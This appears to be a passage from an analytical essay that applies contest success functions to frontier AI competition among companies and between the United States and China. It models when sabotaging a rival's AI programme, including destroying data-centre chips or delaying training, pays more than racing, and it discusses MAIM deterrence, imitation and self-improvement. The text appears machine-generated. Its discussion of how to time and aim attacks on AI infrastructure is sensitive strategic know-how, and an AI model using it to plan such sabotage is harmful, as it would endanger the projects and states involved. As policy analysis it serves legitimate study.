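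If the rival pauses, sabotage raises the chance of winning more than racing does whenever D exceeds 0.15. This threshold again doesn't depend on decisiveness (σ). Racing also makes the winner's own AI less safe, which sabotage need not do.

Because of this difference, a moratorium that removes the incentive to race can still leave an incentive to sabotage. Suppose two evenly matched states have paused, the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −2. With σ at 0.1, each state expects 0.5 from pausing and would expect only 0.45 from racing, so neither races. But if one state stays paused and uses sabotage to set the other back by 0.15, its chance of winning rises to 82%, so sabotage is worthwhile unless its drawbacks exceed 0.32. With σ at 0.2, that threshold falls to 0.18.

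#### Sabotage as a threat

The same formula can represent MAIM. Suppose a disaster now counts as a loss of 1, and one state has paused and threatens to sabotage its equally capable rival by 0.15 if it detects the rival racing. With σ at 0.1, the rival's payoff is 0.5 if it pauses, 0.57 if it races undetected and 0.35 if it races and is sabotaged. The threat deters the rival if the chance of detection is at least 33%. In a more decisive contest, with σ at 0.05, the chance of detection must be at least about 53%. With σ at 0.2, the rival would pause without any threat.

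False alarms weaken the threat of sabotage, because a state that may be attacked anyway has less reason to pause. With σ at 0.1, if a pausing rival has a 20% chance of being sabotaged by mistake, the chance of detecting a racing one has to be at least 61%. The more often either of Arnold's two errors occurs, the rarer the other must be for the threat to work.

Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state at all, because halting its AI programme would leave it about as badly off as having the programme sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, since the state would have to spend resources on protecting its programme and might choose less dangerous methods. In the example, the objection is stronger if the threatening state keeps racing. Its rival then gets 0.06 by pausing, 0.005 by racing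 and being sabotaged, and 0.28 by racing undetected. Because pausing is little better for the rival than being sabotaged, the threatening state would need about an 80% chance of detecting the rival's racing to deter it, compared with 33% if the threatening state had paused.

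## Which form fits frontier AI competition?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable ones, take part in at least three contests at once. They compete for customers, they race to reach a threshold such as automating AI research, and they are part of a contest for strategic advantage between states, chiefly the United States and China. Published models of the AI race usually assume one success function for all of it, but these contests may need different ones. Four questions help to choose a form for each contest: whether the rivals share the prize or one takes it all, whether a lead counts as a ratio or as a gap, how often the lead changes hands, and whether a side with no output loses everything.

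### Companies competing for customers

Customers spread their spending over several companies, because a cheaper model is often good enough. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the top score on its Intelligence Index, 58, at a cost of $10.04 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model in November, is already too expensive for many tasks. A success function for this contest should therefore give each company a share of revenue, rather than give the whole market to a company with a small lead.

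The payoff in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, leads to such a formula, although the model has no success function of its own. In that model, firm 1's profit is e^(uA₁ − vA₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities, u is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and v is the rate at which the rival's capability lowers it. Dividing firm 1's profit by the sum of both profits gives

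firm 1's share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(u + v)(A₁ − A₂)))

This is the logistic difference form with u + v in place of k. If u is 0.06 and v is 0.04, a 3-point lead gives the leader 57% of the profits, and an 8-point lead gives it 69%.

The way researchers measure capability also favours a gap over a ratio. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 scores 158. The index's zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI added 100 to every score, GPT-5.5's advantage would shrink from 5.3% to 3.2%, but the gap would still be 8 points. Of the standard forms, only the difference form gives the same chances of winning on both scales. A ratio form can still be correct for another measure of output, such as an exponential of the score, but not for the score itself.

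The lead changes hands often. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI was one point ahead of Anthropic and two ahead of Google in January 2026. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Google then went ahead with Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. The table shows results from Artificial Analysis for later in the year. The firm changed its tests several times, so scores are comparable only within a row.

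| Date in 2026 | Leading model | Lead over the best model from another company |
|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Nearly 5 points |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), tied | None |
| Late October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1 point |
| Mid-November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | About 3 points |

Anthropic's June lead did not last long. By mid-July, Artificial Analysis scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Claude Fable 5, at roughly a third of the cost per task. Google's position changed even faster. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted that the company's new flagship model had yet to appear. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, one point more than Opus 5.5, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows.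 By then, Fable 5.2, with a score of 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had both passed it.

Even at a single moment, which model leads depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on Kan and colleagues' benchmark, which covers 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. In October, six models each led at least one of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the overall leader by 12 points.

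These changes in the lead suggest that luck and timing matter a great deal in producing the best model. They are much weaker evidence of how strongly customers respond to a better one. A contest can be noisy at the first stage, where spending becomes capability, and decisive at the second, where capability becomes revenue. If every customer switched to the best model on the day of its release, the lead would still change every few months, and each new leader would take the entire market.

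Sabotage would have to do a great deal of damage to reduce an AI company's output to zero. If it ruins the training of the company's next model, the company can still sell its current one or build products on open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The original ratio form, in which zero output means certain defeat, therefore exaggerates what an attacker could gain in this contest.

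### The race to automate AI research

In a threshold race, unlike the contest for customers, arriving first can matter more than having the better product. Suppose the first company to automate AI research wins the whole prize, and each company succeeds at a constant rate. This is the two-laboratory race that leads to the lottery, the ratio form with r = 1. If each company's rate is 0.5 a year, each would take two years on average working alone, and each has a 50% chance of being first.

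Now suppose that an attack stops the rival's research for six months, after which the rival resumes at its old rate. During those six months only the attacker can succeed. The chance that it fails to do so is e^(−0.5 × 0.5), or about 78%. If it fails, the race starts again with even chances. For two sides with the same rate h, a delay of D years therefore gives the attacker

p₁ = 1 − ½ · e^(−hD)

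When h and D are both 0.5, this is 61%. If the attack instead permanently halves the rival's rate, the figure is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 67%.

| Each side's success rate per year | Average wait when working alone | Attacker's chance after a six-month delay | Attacker's chance after halving the rival's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 52% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 61% | 67% |
| 2 | 6 months | 82% | 67% |

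A permanent slowdown of the rival helps the attacker as much in a slow race as in a fast one, because only the ratio of the rates matters, but a temporary delay helps far more in a fast race. At a rate of 0.1 per year, the attacker would have to stop the rival for about four years to gain as much as it would from halving the rival's rate. At 0.5 it would need about ten months, and at 2 about ten weeks.

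The advantage of causing a delay over productive effort also grows with the speed of the race. To reach the same chance of winning without sabotage, a company would have to raise its own rate by 10% in the slow race, 57% in the middle one and more than 300% in the fast one. The exponent r is 1 in all three, so the relative return to causing a delay can rise sharply without the contest becoming more decisive in the usual sense. Earlier results about decisiveness do not cover this case because they treat sabotage as a change in output, while a delay takes away time.

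The lottery also assumes that partial progress doesn't count. If automating research takes ten successive discoveries, and each side makes five a year, the average wait is again two years. Delaying the rival by six months then gives the attacker a 72% chance of being first, compared with 61% in the simple race, and halving the rival's rate gives 94%, compared with 67%. Luck matters less when the race has many small steps, so both kinds of attack improve the attacker's chances more.

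A side that is completely halted has no chance of winning while the halt lasts, which fits the ratio form. Whether the lead changes hands is harder to judge. In the simple race, nobody is ahead until somebody wins. If progress accumulates, someone is ahead, but outsiders may not know who, because companies have unreleased models. That makes it harder for a saboteur to tell which rival is worth delaying.

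A more basic objection is that the threshold may not be sharp. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney argues that there is no single point at which arriving a week earlier would bring supremacy. If automation comes gradually, being first to some milestone is worth little in itself, and rivals compete over the size of the lead.

### States competing for strategic advantage

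Delaney's argument applies most directly to states. In his account, the outcome depends on the gap in capabilities, and China is unlikely to lose its independence if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. This fits the difference form, in which a small lead has a small effect.

Whether the winner takes everything is disputed. Delaney gives a probability of about 70% that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He doubts this mainly because of nuclear weapons. Even a very capable AI would probably fail to disable every warhead, and dozens might survive for retaliation. A state with no advanced AI would then still keep something of value.

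That kind of protection has the same effect as a smaller prize. In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, the winner's advantage can range from nothing to winner-takes-all. If the loser keeps 30% of what the winner gets, an attack that raises the chance of winning by 12 percentage points is worth 8.4% of a safe win instead of 12%. The value of productive effort falls by the same proportion, so the relative return to sabotage stays the same. But attacks that carry a fixed risk, such as retaliation, may no longer be worthwhile.

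While the lead has rotated among companies, the United States has kept a stable lead over China. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

A run like that could occur even if the contest were not highly decisive, because the two sides did not make equal efforts. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In a lottery where each unit of computation is one ticket, a side with 11 times as many tickets wins 92% of the time and would win ten independent draws in a row about 42% of the time. The American record is therefore compatible with an r of only 1.

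Estimates of the present lag vary so much that they leave room for quite different views of the contest:

- In April 2026, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gave a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put it at about 3%.
- In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had upset estimates of a lag of six to 12 months. The US government's testing centre had put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind in April.
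- When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October, the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, widened from 3 points to 12.
- In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind.

Percentages of an index score mean little, since they depend on where the scale starts. A lag in months is more informative, but it depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* examined 17 benchmarks and found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, compared with four to six months on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private tests probably measure the gap better.

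### Self-improvement and imitation

Any current lead would matter much more if it could grow by itself. Delaney summarises the argument that it could. Once a company automates AI research, its AI systems improve the next generation, which then does research even faster, so a small initial lead could turn into an economic advantage and eventually a military one. Some companies are already working towards AI that can improve itself. According to Fortune, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees that stronger coding models were a step towards it.

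Self-improvement can make a lead more decisive even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, a follower that repeats the leader's progress one month later is about 1.2 points behind. Suppose automation doubles the pace every six months for both sides. After a year, the follower is still one month behind, but the gap has grown to 4.4 points. In the logistic form with k = 0.3, this raises the leader's chance of winning from 59% to 79%.

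The trend has been steady so far, with no sign of such an acceleration, but an acceleration can occur without showing up in an index. If each point is harder to gain than the last, research might be speeding up while the score still rises in a straight line.

The case for imitation starts with how quickly open-weight models have caught up with closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in tests of hacking ability, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculates that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from nearly 10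 months around December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months.

Followers can catch up by reading published research, hiring people from the leading companies, training their own models on the outputs of better ones (distillation), or stealing a finished model. Delaney thinks China might count on following quickly and so see no need to attack American projects. But he also argues that a country with much less computing power might not stay competitive even with the same models.

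Both forces appear in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Two American companies start 2027 one month behind the leader and fall further back as the leader's AI speeds up its research. A Chinese company that starts more than six months behind steals the leader's models twice and ends up in front. The scenario is a story and not a measurement, but it shows that automated research and theft could each outweigh the other at different times.

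The two arguments also conflict less than they seem to, because imitation may keep a lead short in months while self-improvement increases the progress made in each month. A four-month lead is about 5 points at the present pace and would be about 15 after a year in which the pace doubled every six months. A lead that stays the same length in months is therefore weak evidence that the contest will stay as undecided as it is now.

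### When the leader's work helps the follower

Imitation is hard to represent with the standard success functions. The ratio form always implies suppression, in which the leader's effort makes the follower's less effective. Sorokin and Matros call the opposite case empowerment and illustrate both with research. Where patents are strong and firms can keep secrets, further research by the firm that invests more strengthens its control over a promising line of work, so the other firm's efforts achieve less. Where knowledge spreads through imitation, reverse engineering, licensing or staff who change jobs, the same research gives the other firm more to build on.

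To allow both cases, they use the formula

p₁ = ½ + (y₁ − y₂)(c₀ − c₁(y₁ + y₂) + f · y₁ · y₂)

and cut it off at 0 and 1. Here c₀ sets the return to the first units of output, c₁ makes returns diminish, and f measures the feedback between the rivals. Suppression corresponds to a positive f and empowerment to a negative one. The last term is necessary because no simpler polynomial that treats the two sides alike lets one side's output change the effectiveness of the other's.

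For example, let c₀ be 0.1 and c₁ be 0.005, and suppose the leader has 2 units of output and the follower has 1. Whether f is 0.01 or −0.01, a little more output raises the follower's chance of winning at a rate of 9 percentage points per unit. The leader then increases its output to 3 units.

| With outputs of 3 and 1 | Suppression (f = 0.01) | Empowerment (f = −0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning | 72% | 60% |
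| Follower's gain per unit of its own output | 6 points | 12 points |
| Leader's gain per unit of its own output | 12 points | 2 points |

Sorokin and Matros do not include sabotage, but the table implies its value. The leader's and follower's chances add up to 1, so removing a unit of the follower's output is worth as much to the leader as that unit is to the follower. If one unit of sabotage destroys one unit of output, the leader in the empowerment column gains six times as much from sabotage as from further work of its own. The follower gains 12 points per unit from its own work and only 2 from sabotage, because damaging the leader also damages the source of the follower's ideas.

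Suppressive contests can differ in which side has more reason to sabotage, depending on how quickly the returns to a side's own output diminish. In the suppression column, the leader's relative return is one half. The lottery is also suppressive, but at outputs of 3 and 1 it gives the leader a relative return of 3.

The leader can use secrecy instead of sabotage. If it could stop enough leaks to raise f from −0.01 to 0.01, its chance of winning would rise from 60% to 72% without any damage to the follower. Restrictions on distillation work this way, because they cut off what the follower learns from others but leave its own research intact.

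Sorokin and Matros warn that their model is static. Applying it to a race that lasts for years therefore requires some care. The leader in the model is the side that currently invests more, not the side that has made more progress, so a company that is ahead in progress but behind in spending would count as the trailing side. Similarly, f describes the environment of a contest, not a phase of it.

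### What losing half the computing power costs

Attacks on AI projects would probably aim at data centres, so their value depends on how computing power becomes capability. A common simplifying assumption is that capability follows the logarithm of computing power, which means that each doubling adds the same number of points. If a doubling adds g points and C is the amount of computing power, then

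capability = constant + g · log₂C

Halving C lowers log₂C by 1, because log₂(C/2) = log₂C − 1, so the victim loses g points of capability whether it had ten thousand chips or a million. An attack that removes a fixed proportion of a victim's computing power therefore subtracts a fixed amount of capability.

If g is 3, losing half its computing power sets either side back 3 points, or about two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. In the logistic form with k = 0.3, that loss lowers a side's chance of winning from 50% to 29%.

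When an attack destroys a fixed number of chips, the side with more computing power can do more harm than it would suffer from the same attack in return. A state with 200,000 chips loses 3 points if 100,000 are destroyed, while a state with a million loses less than half a point. Delaney notes that computing power is now concentrated in a few places, which makes it fairly easy to sabotage. Spreading the same chips over many sites would reduce the share that an attack destroys from half to a small fraction.

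The logarithm is only an approximation, and other things matter besides computing power. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150, with less than a tenth of the training computation, although it came out more than five months later and could draw on newer methods. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 with perhaps seven or eight times as much computation as GPT-5. An attacker that compares only computing power could misjudge both who is ahead and how much an attack would achieve.

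The effect of an attack also depends on its timing. A finished model survives the loss of a data centre if there is a copy elsewhere. If an attack destroys half the victim's chips during training, the victim can still train the same model by running the remaining chips for twice as long, so the attack causes a delay. If AI systems do the research themselves, half the chips can run only half as many of them, so the attack may come close to halving the victim's rate of success. In the simple threshold race, halving that rate gives the attacker a 67% chance of being first, however fast the race is.

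### What each form implies for sabotage

The table matches each contest with a plausible form and an observation that would count against it.

| Contest | Plausible form | Implication for sabotage | Observation that would count against the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies competing for customers | Logistic shares of revenue | Removing a point from a rival gains no more market share than adding one, and the gain lasts until the next release | The same gap in scores matters less and less as all models improve |
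| Race to automate research | Ratio form, with r near 1 or higher if there are many steps | Delays are worth more as the race speeds up | Companies with slightly more resources reach almost every milestone first |
| States competing for advantage | Difference form, with a limit on what the loser can lose | Sabotage is worth most when the states are level | A lead of a few weeks brings lasting dominance |
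| Any contest with strong spillovers | Sorokin and Matros's formula with a negative f | The leader may gain from sabotage or secrecy, while the follower gains little by attacking its source | Followers slow down when the leader invests more |

In the contest for customers, sabotage looks hardly worthwhile. Other companies get part of the benefit, as they do in any contest with several rivals, and a setback of a few points does not last. OpenAI gained 5 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, more than any company's lead over its nearest rival in the table of leading models. An attack that lowered the leader's score by 3 points would no longer matter after one such release.

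Researchers could test the logistic form with data on market shares. If it is correct, a 3-point lead should produce the same ratio between two companies' sales this year as next year, after adjusting for price. If the ratio form applied to the scores themselves, the same lead would have less effect as scores rose. The test would require several years of sales data and a scoring scale that stays the same when the tests change.

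The threshold race is more worrying, because a delay that is hardly worth causing today could become valuable if research speeds up. Delaney counts an attack campaign as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. In the simple race, a six-month delay raises the attacker's chance of winning by 2 percentage points when the research success rate is 0.1, and by 32 points when it is 2. The incentive to attack would therefore grow just when states had the least time to verify what their rivals were doing.

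Researchers could gauge how decisive this race is by recording which company first reaches each milestone in automated research. If two companies have equal resources and partial progress does not count, the winner of one milestone should also win the next about half the time. A much higher rate would suggest that progress accumulates or that the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research. Measuring how much AI tools raise each company's pace would provide the most direct evidence. Leads should widen if the leader gains more from its tools than the follower gains from its own, but not if everyone soon has equally good tools.

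The difference form predicts that states have the most incentive to sabotage each other when they are nearly level. If Kimi K3 and its successors have almost closed the gap, each state gains more from an attack than it did when China was a year behind. If the gap is widening again, both gain less, unless self-improvement has made each month of lead worth more points. The ratio form with subtractive damage would give the leader the higher relative return. Regular attacks by the leader on a much weaker follower would therefore be evidence for the ratio form, but not conclusive evidence, because the leader may also be better at sabotage.

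The restrictions that Ahmed describes offer a partial test of whether spillovers matter. If Chinese companies mainly learn from American models, a crackdown on distillation should slow them soon after it takes effect. But export controls on chips are tightening at the same time, so either policy could be the cause if Chinese companies fall further behind. Comparing those companies with one another would help separate the two effects. Spillovers probably mattered if the companies that relied most on distillation fall behind first, while computing power was probably the tighter constraint if those with the fewest chips do.
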